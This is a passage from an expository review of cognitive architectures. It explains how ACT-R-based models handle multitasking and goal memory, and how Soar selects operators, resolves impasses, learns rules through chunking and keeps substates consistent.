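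The model has difficulty with some other findings too. In some experiments, people are slower to return to a task they have just left than to one they left longer ago. A recent goal has decayed less, so the model predicts the opposite. (The stack does not explain this result either.)

The photocopier poses the opposite problem, because the model makes forgetting the original too likely. While someone is making copies, that goal acts as a cue for its steps. Afterwards the cue is gone, so under the model people should normally forget the original, yet they usually remember it. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people learn to use another cue, such as the step just before, but leave this for others to test.

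### One executive for every pair of tasks

ACT-R's designers removed the stack from the next version, mainly because such perfect memory was implausible. The goal buffer now held one goal, and the architecture had no mechanism for sharing time between two tasks. Modellers usually wrote a supervisor for each combination of tasks, as Kieras and colleagues had done in EPIC. Salvucci (2005), in *A Multitasking General Executive for Compound Continuous Tasks*, criticises this approach, which he had used himself to model dialling a phone while driving. His driving and dialling rules each set the other task as the goal, so removing the phone would have broken the driving model. Drivers who worked this way would also need to learn new rules for every gadget they used.

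Salvucci's replacement was a general executive, built into the architecture, that could combine any two models without changes to either. It keeps a queue of active goals, each with a target start time. Whenever a rule creates or removes a goal, the executive puts the goal with the earliest start time in the goal buffer.

Suppose one task is to check the road and the other is to tune the radio. A road check takes 100 milliseconds, and the next is due 200 milliseconds after it ends. Each tuning step takes 150 milliseconds, and the next can start at once. The road check runs first, so the next one is due at 300 milliseconds. The first tuning step runs from 100 to 250. The second is ready before the road check is due, so it runs next, until 400, and the road check starts 100 milliseconds late. The executive also adds some noise to the start times because people's sense of time is imprecise.

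In one test, seven people in a driving simulator dialled familiar ten-digit phone numbers. They took 4.46 seconds when they were not driving and 5.01 seconds when they were. Driving delayed the first, fourth and seventh digits, which begin the three groups in an American phone number, but had no significant effect on the others. The model showed the same pattern because it can switch tasks only when a rule sets a new goal, and its dialling rules set one for each group. The result confirms that people switch between groups of digits, but it doesn't explain how they come to divide up a task they have just learned, because Salvucci chose how to divide the model's task.

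He offers modellers two guidelines for dividing up a task. A model should set a new goal when it repeats a procedure and when it faces a significant wait for a movement or perception. He admits that he cannot yet define "significant".

The queue also has the same problem that discredited the stack. Its goals do not decay or interfere with one another, so the model can never forget to return to driving. Salvucci acknowledges this but argues that it matters little when people switch tasks every second or so and seeing the road keeps reminding them to drive. It would matter more for someone who leaves a task for several minutes.

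### Threads without an executive

Salvucci's executive could also waste time, because it allowed only one goal to be active at once. If the current task was waiting for a finger to move, the other task might have to wait as well. *Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) proposed that the goal buffer could hold several goals at once. A thread is all the processing that serves one goal, including the rules that fire for that goal and the work those rules request from other modules. One thread can be moving a finger while another is looking at the road.

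The threads still have to share the modules, each of which handles one request at a time. Salvucci and Taatgen call the threads "greedy" because they request a module as soon as they need it, and "polite" because they release it as soon as they have used the result. Until then, any other thread that needs the module has to wait. Only one rule can fire per cycle, so when threads compete to fire one, the thread that has gone longest without firing a rule goes first. This prevents any thread from shutting out the others.

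Salvucci and Taatgen compare this to a cook with several orders. The fish can bake while the pasta boils, but the cake has to wait for the oven. If the water boils just as the oven reaches its temperature, one dish has to wait for the cook. The cook can follow the steps for each dish without a recipe for making all three at once.

The theory accounts well for Schumacher and colleagues' experiment, in which people responded to a tone and to a position on a screen. Combining the tasks slowed participants considerably at first, but by the fifth day they were about as fast at both together as at each alone. In the model, the two threads interfere early on because both have to retrieve their instructions from declarative memory, which handles only one retrieval at a time. Production compilation gradually removes the need for these retrievals, so the interference disappears without either thread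 having to learn anything about the other.

Schumacher and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the leftmost position went with the rightmost finger and so on. On the sixth day, some participants were still slower when they did both tasks together, but others had no difficulty. Salvucci and Taatgen assumed that people had to retrieve these unnatural pairings from memory. Under that assumption, their model fitted the average times well, but it does not explain why only some people overcame the interference.

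Salvucci and Taatgen then modeled the joystick-and-arrows task on which Kieras and colleagues' general executives had failed. They wrote a few rules for each task and ran them as two threads, with no rules for combining them. The model's average tracking errors typically differed from the participants' by only about 0.7 pixels, although it predicted their response times to the arrows less well. A general mechanism can therefore work on this task, so the failure of EPIC's general executives does not show that people need a supervisor designed for each combination of tasks.

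Driving provides a test in which the tasks do not compete for the eyes or hands. In a study by Alm and Nilsson, drivers followed a car that sometimes braked suddenly. Meanwhile, they listened to sentences, decided whether each made sense, and tried to remember the last words. The sentence task delayed the drivers' braking by 0.56 seconds and the model's by 0.54. The model brakes late because both threads need to fire many rules. Salvucci and Taatgen argue that EPIC would predict no delay, since it can fire any number of rules at once.

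The model's braking times were much less accurate. The drivers reacted in about 1.6 seconds without the sentences and 2.2 with them, while the model took 1.00 and 1.54. Salvucci and Taatgen cannot explain the discrepancy. They took the driving model from another of their simulations, where its braking times were about right. Still, the model reacts more than half a second too soon, so it may be missing something that drivers do before they brake, and the extra task could be slowing that down as well.

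### One scratch pad for several tasks

A threaded model can have several goals at once, but it still has only one imaginal buffer, the scratch pad for intermediate results. *Modeling Triple-Tasking without Customized Cognitive Control* (Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn, 2009) calls the buffer's contents the problem state. If two tasks both need the buffer, the model has to swap problem states each time it changes task. The old one goes into declarative memory, and the model has to retrieve the other task's problem state and spend 200 milliseconds restoring it. It may also retrieve an out-of-date version and make a mistake.

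Borst and colleagues tested this by having participants alternate between entering one digit of a subtraction and one letter of a word. Each task had an easy version that required no notes. In the hard subtraction, participants had to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column. In the hard typing task, the word disappeared after the first letter, so they had to remember it and their place in it. They therefore needed two sets of notes only when both tasks were hard.

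As the model predicted, participants typed most slowly when both tasks were hard, and no other combination slowed their typing significantly. They were also slowest and least accurate at subtraction in that condition, and the slowdown was greater than the difficulty of each task would explain separately.

In a second experiment, participants also listened to short stories and answered questions about them. Listening had no effect on their typing speed and slowed their subtraction only slightly. A separate group who only listened answered 89% of the questions correctly, and participants did noticeably worse than that group only when both of the other tasks were hard. In the model, listening uses declarative memory when the other tasks leave it free. Constantly swapping problem states leaves less time for listening, so the model misses words. The model cannot answer questions, so Borst and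 colleagues compared the percentage of words it processed with the percentage of questions people got right, and the two matched roughly.

These experiments are better evidence for the bottleneck than against an executive. The computer locked each task after every response, so participants never had to decide when to switch between subtraction and typing. Borst and colleagues accept that a customised executive could have produced the same results in the first experiment. For the second, they argue that such an executive would need elaborate rules for switching to the story at every word, and that people would have to learn such rules for each new combination of tasks. This is a reasonable argument from simplicity, but the response times do not rule out an executive.

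The evidence for the bottleneck is also limited, because two hard tasks might interfere more than one hard task even if people had a general pool of mental capacity instead. Salvucci and Taatgen admit that limited-capacity theories can imitate a module that handles one request at a time. They prefer such modules because these make stricter predictions and do not require the modeller to estimate how much capacity each process uses.

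### Where priorities come from

Threaded cognition resolves conflicts by favouring the thread that has waited longest, regardless of how important its task is, so responding to an approaching lorry gets no priority over a phone call. In the dialling model, the driver still attends to the road until the car is stable, because the driving rules test for stability and repeat the steering routine at once if the car fails the test. Salvucci and Taatgen removed the rules for switching to a particular other task, but some of the judgement about when to switch remains in the task's own rules.

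They have a similar difficulty with instructions. In another of Schumacher and colleagues' experiments, participants had to give priority to the tone. They then responded more slowly to the position when it appeared soon after the tone, even though they had learned to do both tasks at once. Salvucci and Taatgen reproduced this by starting the second thread only when the spoken response to the tone began. Their model fitted the times closely, but it leaves out how a person turns an instruction to prioritize one task into a decision to delay the other.

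Salvucci and Taatgen accept that people sometimes plan their multitasking deliberately, and suggest that an additional, supervisory thread could do this. Such a thread would need rules for comparing tasks, and the theory would have to explain how people acquire them, as Salvucci and Taatgen ask of earlier theories of the executive. They can reasonably reply that most everyday multitasking does not need this kind of planning, and their simulations support that for tasks lasting a few seconds.

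Neither threaded cognition nor Altmann and Trafton's account of memory explains how a person decides that a goal can be set aside, and this gap shows in longer tasks. Goals in the threaded goal buffer do not decay, and neither do goals in the ordinary buffer. Altmann and Trafton's model covers goals that a person has already set aside and has to retrieve. In both kinds of model, the modeller decides when a goal can be set aside and writes that into the rules.

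## How Soar chooses an operator

Soar chooses between operators, which are units of deliberate action or reasoning such as moving a block or recalling a fact. Every rule that matches can fire, and many of the rules either propose operators or supply reasons for and against them. A fixed procedure then combines the reasons and selects one operator, unless the reasons do not settle the choice. In ACT-R, the matching rules compete and one always fires, even when there is little basis for choosing between them.

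### One move in the blocks world

The Soar manual explains the architecture using an example with three blocks, A, B and C, which all start on a table. The goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. Laird (1995), in *Blocksworld Soar Rules*, solves this problem with nine rules, one of which only prints messages.

Soar works in cycles of five phases. In the input phase, it adds new perceptions to working memory. This program has no camera or robot arm, so the input phase adds nothing, and a rule describes the three blocks instead.

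In the proposal phase, rules fire in waves. In one wave, rules record that each block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. A proposal rule then matches six times, once for each way of putting one block on another, and so proposes six operators. In the next wave, another rule marks all six as indifferent, so Soar can choose among them at random. The phase ends when no more rules are waiting to fire.

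In the decision phase, Soar selects one operator, such as "move B onto C". In the application phase, two rules match this operator and fire together. One deletes the fact that B is on the table, and the other adds the fact that B is on C. Soar automatically removes the fact that C is clear. In the output phase, Soar sends any commands to the outside world, but this program has none.

On the next cycle, the proposal rule matches in three ways: A onto B, B onto A, and B back onto the table. If Soar picks the first, a rule that detects the finished tower halts the program. Otherwise, Soar keeps moving blocks at random. Its chance of finishing in two moves, the minimum, is 1/6 × 1/3, or 1 in 18.

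### Why an operator needs several rules

An ACT-R rule specifies both an action and the conditions for taking it. In Soar, proposal rules determine when an operator is worth considering, evaluation rules compare it with the alternatives, and application rules carry it out. Soar's *Part I*, a tutorial for programmers, explains that Soar separates these rules because an agent may need to consider the same action in several situations, select it for several reasons, and carry it out in several ways.

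A programmer can therefore improve the blocks program by adding rules, without changing the existing ones. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, suggests an evaluation rule that rejects any move of a block that is already part of the tower. If C on the table counts as the bottom of the tower, this rule excludes two of the six opening moves. Once B is on C, it also excludes moving B, which leaves only the move that finishes the tower. The chance of finishing in two moves rises from 1 in 18 to 1 in 4. Further rules could add advice from a plan or a human instructor, and Soar would combine it with the existing advice at its next choice.

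In ACT-R, the programmer would have to add the new test to the rule that moves blocks, or write a competing rule and make sure it had a higher utility. Nason and Laird point out in *Soar-RL* that ACT-R has no direct way to encode a preference for one rule over another. Laird adds that Soar can learn the three kinds of knowledge separately, whereas ACT-R learns a whole rule at a time.

Johnson (1997), in *Control in Act-R and Soar*, describes ACT-R's choice as automatic and Soar's as based on knowledge, but he doesn't think the difference is absolute. An ACT-R agent could put descriptions of its possible actions into working memory and reason about them before acting. The modeller would then have to write Soar's method of choosing into ACT-R's rules.

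### How preferences produce a choice

A preference is a statement by a rule about whether Soar should select an operator. There are several types:

| Preference | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | The operator is a candidate. |
| Reject | The operator is not a candidate. |
| Require | The agent must select the operator to achieve its goal. |
| Prohibit | The agent cannot achieve its goal if it selects the operator. |
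| Better, worse | The operator is better or worse than another, named operator. |
| Best | The operator beats any candidate that is not also best, unless a direct comparison favours the other one. |
| Worst | Soar should select the operator only if there is no alternative. |
| Indifferent | The operator is as good as the other candidates, or as one named candidate. |
| Numeric | The operator is indifferent, and a number biases the random choice. |

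Soar keeps preferences in a separate memory that rules cannot read, so a rule cannot check whether other rules have already favoured or rejected an operator. The exception is acceptable preferences, which also appear in working memory so that evaluation rules can detect which operators are available.

In the decision phase, Soar goes through eight steps in a fixed order:

1. If exactly one operator has a require preference and no rule prohibits it, Soar selects it. If rules require two operators, or require and prohibit the same one, the result is a constraint failure.
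2. Otherwise, Soar collects all the acceptable operators.
3. It removes any that a rule prohibits.
4. It removes any that a rule rejects. If one operator is left, Soar selects it. If none is left, the result is a "no-change", meaning that Soar has nothing to select.
5. It removes every operator that is worse than another remaining candidate. If one is left, Soar selects it. If none is left, the result is a conflict.
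6. If any remaining operators are marked best, it removes the others. If one is left, Soar selects it.
7. It removes operators marked worst, unless all of them are. If one is left, Soar selects it.
8. If all the remaining operators are indifferent to one another, Soar chooses among them, normally at random. If not, the result is a tie.

Suppose A, B, C and D are four acceptable operators. One rule rejects D, and another makes A better than B. Step 4 removes D and step 5 removes B. No preference ranks A and C against each other or makes them indifferent, so Soar declares a tie at step 8. If a further rule makes A better than C, step 5 removes both B and C, and Soar selects A.

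Now suppose that A and B are the only candidates, and that one rule makes A better than B while another makes B better than A. Step 5 removes both, and Soar declares a conflict. This can easily happen, because programmers may write the two rules at different times and for different purposes, and Soar does not check that they agree.

If one rule marks B best but another makes A better than B, Soar selects A, because it makes direct comparisons first. The manual calls this counterintuitive, but its reason is that knowledge about two operators should override knowledge about only one. The order of the steps also explains why Soar needs both "reject" and "prohibit". A require preference overrides a rejection, because Soar checks for required operators first, but it does not override a prohibition.

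Ties, conflicts, constraint failures and no-changes are all impasses, and Soar responds to each by creating a substate in which to work on the problem. In the blocks program, Soar can choose a move at random only because a rule has marked the moves as indifferent. It never chooses at random just because it lacks preferences.

### Learned values

This scheme originally could not represent habits or degrees of preference. Johnson cites experiments by Lovett and Anderson in which people had to make a stick of a given length by adding or subtracting shorter and longer ones. People tended to start with the stick closest to the target length, but they also favoured whichever strategy had worked more often in the past. ACT-R could model this with utilities, but Soar kept no record of how often an operator had succeeded, and its choices were largely deterministic. A programmer could make operator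 A twice as likely as operator B by proposing A twice and marking every proposal as indifferent. But Johnson objects that this treated unequal operators as equals and prevented Soar from ever reaching a tie.

Soar's designers later added numeric preferences, and Nason and Laird made them learnable. In their system, a reinforcement-learning rule tests for a proposed operator and gives it a number. If several such rules match, Soar adds their numbers to get the operator's value, *Q*, which estimates the future reward from selecting it. After the agent has applied the operator and selected the next one, Soar calculates a correction:

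δ = α(*r* + γ*Q*′ − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward received, *Q*′ is the value of the next operator, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, gives an example in which two rules contribute 2.3 and −1, so *Q* is 1.3. The agent receives a reward of 1 and then selects an operator worth 0.5. With the default values of α (0.3) and γ (0.9), the correction is 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3), or 0.045. Soar divides this equally between the two rules, which now contribute 2.3225 and −0.9775.

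ACT-R changes utilities only when a reward arrives, but Soar can learn at every step from the value of the next operator. This could help an agent that is stuck in a loop. If every operator in the loop has a value of 1 and no reward arrives, each selection changes an operator's value by 0.3 × (0.9 − 1), or −0.03. The alternatives keep their values, so they gradually become more likely to be selected. But if all the values start at zero, going round the loop does not change them.

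The programmer also has to decide how strongly the numbers influence the choice. One option, Boltzmann selection, uses the same kind of formula as ACT-R, with a setting called temperature in place of √2 × *s*. If two operators have values of 6 and 5, the first has a 73% chance of selection at a temperature of 1, but only 51% at the default temperature of 25. According to Soar's *decide*, the standard policy favours higher values, but gives every operator an equal chance if any value is zero or negative. The manual therefore recommends changing the policy when learning is on.

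Whatever the policy, learned numbers influence the choice only at step 8, after all the other preferences have not settled it. Laird considers this a safeguard. A robot can learn from experience how fast to approach an object, while a hand-written rule rejects any movement that would cause a collision. The robot then doesn't have to crash to learn that crashing is bad, and a high learned value cannot override the rejection.

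This protection covers only dangers that the programmer has foreseen and that the robot can detect. A require preference from some other rule could also override the rejection, so "prohibit" would be the safer choice. Another drawback is that Soar treats an operator with a numeric preference as indifferent. If all the remaining candidates have one, Soar will choose between them even when it has too little experience for the numbers to mean much. Without the numbers, it would have declared a tie and could have deliberated before choosing.

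Laird also expects the combination to speed up learning, and there is some evidence for this. Nason and Laird tested it on a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals have to cross a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. An agent with only learned numbers was generally successful by the end of 500 attempts, though some early attempts were very long. They then added one rule, which marked any move that undid the previous one as worst. The agent learned considerably faster, and its attempts were much shorter, so the plot of their lengths needed a scale of only 45 moves instead of 250.

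A second test of learning used Eaters, a game in which the agent moves around a board collecting food. Bonus food earned 10 points, normal food 5 and an empty square none. The agent learned values of 50.12, 29.38 and 5.66 for moving to these three kinds of square. It then performed as well as an agent with hand-written preferences that ranked the squares the same way, though the right ranking was obvious in this game. Neither test involved a dangerous action, so the case for the safeguard rests on the order of the eight steps.

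### What Soar withdraws and what it keeps

A proposal lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. If a rule proposes that a robot move forward when its path is clear, Soar withdraws the proposal as soon as an obstacle comes within range. Soar withdraws other preferences and simple inferences such as "C is clear" in the same way, so it needs no rules to detect when they are out of date.

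The effects of applying an operator have to outlast the conditions that allowed it. The agent can move A onto B only if B is clear, but once A is there, B is no longer clear. If the effect disappeared along with its conditions, A would be back on the table as soon as it had moved. Soar therefore keeps the changes made by application rules until another rule removes them.

The programmer has to write a rule for that removal. Without the rule that deletes B's old position, the blocks program would list B as both on the table and on C. The Soar tutorial's version of Eaters also needs a rule to delete each movement command after the agent carries it out.

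Soar can also abandon an operator it has already selected. After each wave of rules, it checks the preferences again. If the operator is no longer proposed or another is now preferable, Soar deselects it immediately, but waits until the next decision phase to select a replacement so that all the relevant rules can fire first. In Norman and Shallice's theory, a schema that has gained control can keep it even if its activation falls. A Soar operator has no such protection, which lets an agent react quickly but could also make it hesitate. For example, the robot might repeatedly start and stop if a faulty sensor kept reporting and then losing an obstacle.

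### Goals and the size of working memory

Soar has no equivalent of ACT-R's goal buffer and no predefined structure for a goal. A programmer can make a goal explicit by describing it in working memory, where rules can compare it with the present situation. The blocks program leaves its goal implicit, and only the rule that halts the program describes the tower. To build a different tower, the programmer would have to change that rule instead of just changing a description in working memory. According to the manual, explicit goals have many advantages, but some goals are hard to describe this way.

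The rules for withdrawing information also apply to explicit goals, so the programmer determines how firmly an agent commits to a goal. If a rule infers the goal of recharging whenever a robot's battery is low, the goal disappears once the battery is charged. If applying an operator creates the goal of fetching a parcel, the goal stays until a rule deletes it, even if somebody else has already fetched the parcel. The agent therefore needs a rule for reconsidering that goal.

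Soar is unlikely to delete such a goal because of low activation. It can delete items from working memory when their activation falls below a threshold, but Laird reports that programmers rarely use this feature, because an agent's own reasoning usually removes what it no longer needs. Soar also deletes anything that is no longer connected to the agent's current state. Working memory has no size limit, so Soar does not delete items to make room for others.

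Laird considers this perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R. ACT-R's few buffers make its models more realistic, but its agents must do extra work to store and retrieve intermediate results. Developers of practical ACT-R systems often get around this limit by adding buffers for a particular task, such as understanding language. This makes the agent more capable but weakens the limit that made the model realistic.

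Soar avoids this extra work but loses a natural explanation for some human errors. A Soar agent solving the Tower of Hanoi could keep every unfinished goal in working memory and always return to the right one. It would then have the same unrealistically perfect memory as ACT-R's old goal stack, unless the modeller added forgetting.

Soar's working memory has no size limit, but the more it contains, the longer Soar takes to match its rules against it, so agents have to keep most of their long-term knowledge elsewhere. Laird mentions agents that store goals for future situations in episodic memory, Soar's record of past experience. A goal stored there cannot affect the choice of an operator until the agent retrieves it, so the agent can still miss the moment to act on it.

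## What Soar does when it cannot choose or act

When a Soar agent cannot choose or apply an operator, the architecture treats this as a sign that the agent lacks knowledge. It declares an impasse and creates a substate, a separate context in which the agent can look for what is missing by planning, searching its long-term memories or asking somebody for advice. Soar can then turn the result into a new rule, so that the same impasse does not happen again. Laird contrasts this with AI systems that choose at random or stop when their knowledge runs out.

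### What counts as an impasse

Laird distinguishes three types of impasse. Either no rule has proposed an operator, or the preferences do not settle which of several operators to select, or the agent has selected an operator but cannot finish applying it. The Soar manual treats ties and conflicts separately and adds constraint failures. Each type calls for a different remedy:

| Impasse | Cause | What resolves it |
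|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No operator is available. | A proposal for a new operator |
| Tie | The preferences do not separate the remaining operators. | Preferences that favour one, eliminate the others or make them all indifferent |
| Conflict | Two operators are each better than the other. | A preference that requires one or eliminates the other |
| Constraint failure | Rules require two operators, or require and prohibit the same one. | Withdrawal of enough of these preferences to remove the contradiction |
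| Operator no-change | The selected operator remains unfinished. | Steps that carry it out, or a change that makes Soar deselect it |

The last type can also occur when no knowledge is missing. For example, a robot may need many cycles to drive across a room, and usually it only has to wait until it arrives.

Impasses also reveal only missing or contradictory knowledge. If a faulty rule marks a bad move as best, Soar selects that move without an impasse. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, accept that the agent has to recover later, for example by backtracking. Impasses therefore cover only some of the situations that Norman and Shallice assigned to their supervisor. An unfamiliar task tends to cause impasses because the agent has few rules for it, but a strong habit comes with clear preferences and causes none, so the agent needs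 another rule to oppose it.

### One tie from start to finish

Suppose the blocks-world program has put B on C and A is still on the table. It can finish the tower by moving A onto B, or it can move B onto A or back onto the table. Without the rule that marks these moves as indifferent, Soar has no basis for choosing and declares a tie.

When operators tie, Soar creates a substate and records in working memory the tie, the operators involved and the state in which it arose. Rules can test this record like anything else in working memory. The substate has its own preferences, and the usual procedure for proposing, selecting and applying operators runs inside it.

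The agent still needs rules to handle a tie. The version of Soar that Rosenbloom and colleagues describe came with 55 default rules for responding to impasses, 33 of which set up look-ahead after a tie. Without such rules, the agent's substate would contain no operators, which would cause another impasse and another substate, and so on without end.

In this example, the default rules propose three new operators, one to evaluate each move. If another rule puts the evaluation of "A onto B" first, Soar selects that operator. But no rule rates the move, so Soar cannot apply the operator. This second impasse creates a second substate below the first.

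In the lower substate, the agent copies the positions of the blocks and moves A onto B in the copy. The program's goal rule, modified to report success instead of halting, matches the copied tower. The agent passes this success up to the first substate, where a default rule converts it into a "best" preference for the real move. Soar can now select that move in the top state. It deletes both substates, including the copied blocks, and keeps the preference.

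To look ahead, an agent must be able to predict what its actions will do. The blocks program can already do this, because the rules that move blocks in working memory can also move copies of them. A robot needs additional rules or memories that describe the effects of its movements, and the quality of its plans depends on how accurate those descriptions are.

The agent may also have to judge a move that does not reach the goal at once. Laird gives the example of a robot choosing which adjacent room to enter. It can imagine being in each room and compare how close each is to its destination, or keep planning until it finds a complete route. Which method it uses depends on what the agent's rules can evaluate and how they combine the results, since Soar has no built-in planner to make that choice.

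### Breaking a task into steps

Soar creates the same kind of substate when the agent selects an operator that it cannot apply directly. Suppose a robot selects the operator "fetch" but has no rules for applying it. This causes an operator no-change impasse, and rules that match this situation propose smaller operators, such as remembering the present location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of these may need substates of their own, until the agent reaches operators that directly control its wheels or gripper, while "fetch" stays selected in the top state.

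In each substate, Soar selects the next operator according to the current situation and the available rules, so the programmer does not have to write these steps as a fixed sequence. If the object is already in view, for example, the rules need not propose a search.

Rosenbloom and colleagues show how a whole procedure can arise this way. To subtract 3 from 22, their agent first selects an operator that writes the difference in the units column. The operator cannot apply because 2 is less than 3. By default, the agent then uses the substate to look for a situation in which the operator would apply. It selects an operator that adds 10 to the top digit, but the agent must borrow from the next column before that operator can apply, so it reaches a second impasse. The agent borrows, adds 10 to the 2, and writes 9. Nobody had given this version of the agent a hierarchy of subtraction goals, although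 it had already learned which operators to prefer.

Soar's goals therefore come from the architecture as well as from the rules that describe the task. When Soar reaches an impasse, the architecture sets the goal of resolving it and keeps that goal until the impasse is gone.

### How the levels affect one another

The agent can have a stack of substates, each created by an impasse in the state above it. A substate can read everything in the states above it and has its own buffers for semantic memory (facts) and episodic memory (past experiences), but only the top state has buffers for perception and movement. A substate that needs to move a robot's arm must place the command in the top state, where other rules can monitor it.

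Rules for higher states keep matching while Soar deliberates in a substate. In each phase of its cycle, Soar processes states from oldest to newest, so it deals with a change in the top state before doing more work on the substates. In Laird's example, an agent is deliberating over which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one. Soar withdraws the proposals for moving the missing blocks and selects the remaining proposal. The substate disappears at once, even if the agent was halfway through a plan.

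When an impasse ends without a result from a substate, Soar learns no rule, because the agent's reasoning did not produce the solution. The manual calls such an impasse "eliminated" and uses "resolved" only for impasses that end because a substate supplied a result.

### Turning deliberation into a rule

Soar automatically learns new rules from its reasoning in substates, a process called chunking. Whenever a substate adds a result to a state above it, Soar works backwards through the rules that fired to find the facts in the higher state that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action.

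In the blocks example, the result is the "best" preference for moving A onto B. Soar traces it as follows:

1. The rule that created the preference tested whether the imagined move had succeeded. The record of that success existed only in the substates, so Soar looks for the rule that created it.
2. That rule tested for A on B, B on C and C on the table in the copy.
3. A was on B in the copy because the agent had simulated the proposed move. The other two facts came from the top state.

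Soar has now traced everything back to the top state, and it learns this rule:

*If a proposed operator moves A onto B, B is on C, and C is on the table, then that operator is best.*

The next time the blocks are in these positions, the rule will fire as soon as the agent proposes the move, preventing a tie. The rule leaves out the other two moves because the agent did not use them in its reasoning. It names A, B and C because the program's goal rule names them. If the program had described its goal in working memory instead, Soar could have learned a rule that worked for other towers.

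The type of impasse determines what kind of rule Soar learns. A tie leads to an evaluation rule, a state no-change to a proposal rule, and an operator no-change to an application rule. The robot that worked out how to fetch something could learn to carry out parts of the task without a substate. Production compilation in ACT-R merges two consecutive rules, whereas Soar's chunking can replace a long episode of reasoning. The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* reports that a single learned rule can replace hundreds of rule firings in some real-world agents.

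Older versions of chunking learned rules that were too specific. They recorded the exact values that had matched in the substate and could generalise only over Soar's internal labels for objects. In 2022, Mazin Assanie completed a dissertation on a new version that also records why each rule matched, by tracking which variables refer to the same thing and what limits the rules placed on their values.

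The manual compares rules that an arithmetic agent learned before and after this change. One old rule writes 3 as the answer to a column with 0 above 7, but only if the next two top digits to the left are 0 and 5. It would help with the units column of 500 − 207 but not of 600 − 207. The corresponding new rule applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the next top digit is 0 and the one after that is at least 1, so it covers every problem that needs the same pattern of borrowing. The agent learned 1,263 rules with the old version and only 8 with the new one. This is strong evidence that the new rules are more general, though the task's regular structure makes generalising unusually easy.

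### Rules that Soar should not learn

A learned rule is correct only if it always produces the result the original deliberation would have. Soar does not learn a rule from reasoning that depended on a random choice or on numeric preferences, because the same reasoning might produce a different result next time. This excludes much of what an agent decides by reinforcement learning. Laird plans to allow such rules once the agent has enough experience to show that they are very probably correct.

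Deterministic reasoning can also produce a bad rule, usually because the rule leaves out a condition that matters. Suppose a robot uses a substate to check for obstacles and note any it finds. If there are no notes, it decides to move forward. Soar can trace the facts that led to a decision, but it has no general way to work out why a note was absent from the substate. It may therefore learn a rule that moves the robot forward without requiring a clear path. A programmer can make Soar discard rules learned from this kind of reasoning. Soar keeps them by default because the omission is often harmless and some agents would otherwise learn nothing.

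Facts from long-term memory cause a similar problem. If the robot recalls in a substate that its charger is in the kitchen, Soar treats the fact as part of the substate and leaves it out of the conditions of the rule it learns. The robot could then learn to go to the kitchen whenever its battery is low and keep doing so after somebody moves the charger. Programmers sometimes use this omission to teach an agent from instructions. The agent recalls an instruction in a substate and learns a rule that lets it act without recalling the instruction again.

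Removing deliberation can also remove a useful delay. In an early version of the subtraction agent, the learned rules wrote all the answers and borrowing marks at once, so Rosenbloom and colleagues had to turn off chunking for goals that involved writing. Chunking is still off by default in Soar, although the manual calls it a core capability.

### Keeping up with a changing world

Substates create another problem when the world changes during deliberation. Soar keeps the changes that operators make, so a conclusion that an operator added in a substate can remain after it no longer fits the states above.

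*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) describes this problem in TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. The program has more than 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep. In a substate, the agent counts the friendly and enemy planes before an attack. It attacks defensively if the enemy has more planes and offensively otherwise. If an enemy plane then flees, the count is out of date, but the agent may continue its defensive attack because no rule has made it count again.

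Programmers could write a rule for every such case, but they would have to foresee how each subtask might depend on every state above it. Soar could instead record the reasons for each stored conclusion and withdraw only the conclusions affected by a change. In a flight simulator, this at least doubled the time the agent needed, and the agent's memory use kept growing.

Wray and Laird's solution was to delete the whole substate. Soar keeps a list of the facts in higher states that the substate's lasting conclusions depend on, and removes the substate if any of them changes. If the impasse still exists, Soar creates a new substate and the agent starts again. This also prevents a fault in chunking. Previously, a driving agent whose substate lasted while a traffic light changed could learn a rule that required the light to be red and green at once.

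Wray and Laird tested the method by having agents build a three-block tower from 981 starting positions. The new agent made 62% more decisions than the old one because it often had to restart its substates, yet it used about 5% less processing time. They attribute the reduction to rules that took less computation to match, and warn that this might not happen in other tasks.

Wray and Laird also compared pairs of simulated pilots on ten-minute patrols. The leader's processing time fell from 1.7 to 1.0 seconds, and the follower's fell from 12.6 to 2.2 seconds. But they had to modify about 40% of the old agents' rules to suit the new method. Among other changes, they moved commands to the aircraft into the top state, which stopped the follower from issuing the same command twice. Much of the follower's improvement came from this change, so the figures do not isolate the effect of deleting substates,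 though they show that restarting need not make an agent slow overall.

It can still slow an agent at a critical moment. The old pilots fired a missile 0.27 seconds after an enemy came into range, while the new ones took 0.95 seconds. Wray and Laird had split the launch into more steps, and the rapidly changing situation kept interrupting the launch.

A programmer can prevent these interruptions by having the agent copy the relevant facts into the top state and work from the copies, so that the substate no longer depends on facts that keep changing. Wray and Laird describe the copies as a deliberate commitment, which another rule has to end when the task is complete. The programmer therefore has to decide in advance which tasks to protect from interruption.

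When Soar deletes a substate, it also deletes any record there of unfinished tasks. Wray and Laird discuss a cook who should turn off the stove before taking an injured child to hospital. If the fact that the stove is on exists only in the cooking substate, the agent will lose it when it abandons the meal. The agent therefore has to store in the top state anything it may need after an interruption, and it needs rules for acting on that information. Wray and Laird suggest that a relevant change could instead prompt the agent to consider whether to abandon the substate, but they did not test this.

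### The cost of thinking and of learned rules

Deliberation takes time even if nothing interrupts it. In the blocks example, Soar needs at least five decisions to make one move. Two create substates, one selects the evaluation, one selects the imagined move and the last selects the real one. At 50 milliseconds per decision, the move takes at least 250 milliseconds, compared with 50 after learning.

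A search can become much larger as the number of choices and steps grows. When all three blocks are on the table, there are 18 possible sequences of two moves, while a problem with ten choices at each of five steps has 100,000 sequences. Laird says the agent can monitor the time in a substate and settle for an imperfect or even random choice when it has to act. The programmer must supply the rules for this, which have to determine when further thought is no longer worth the delay.

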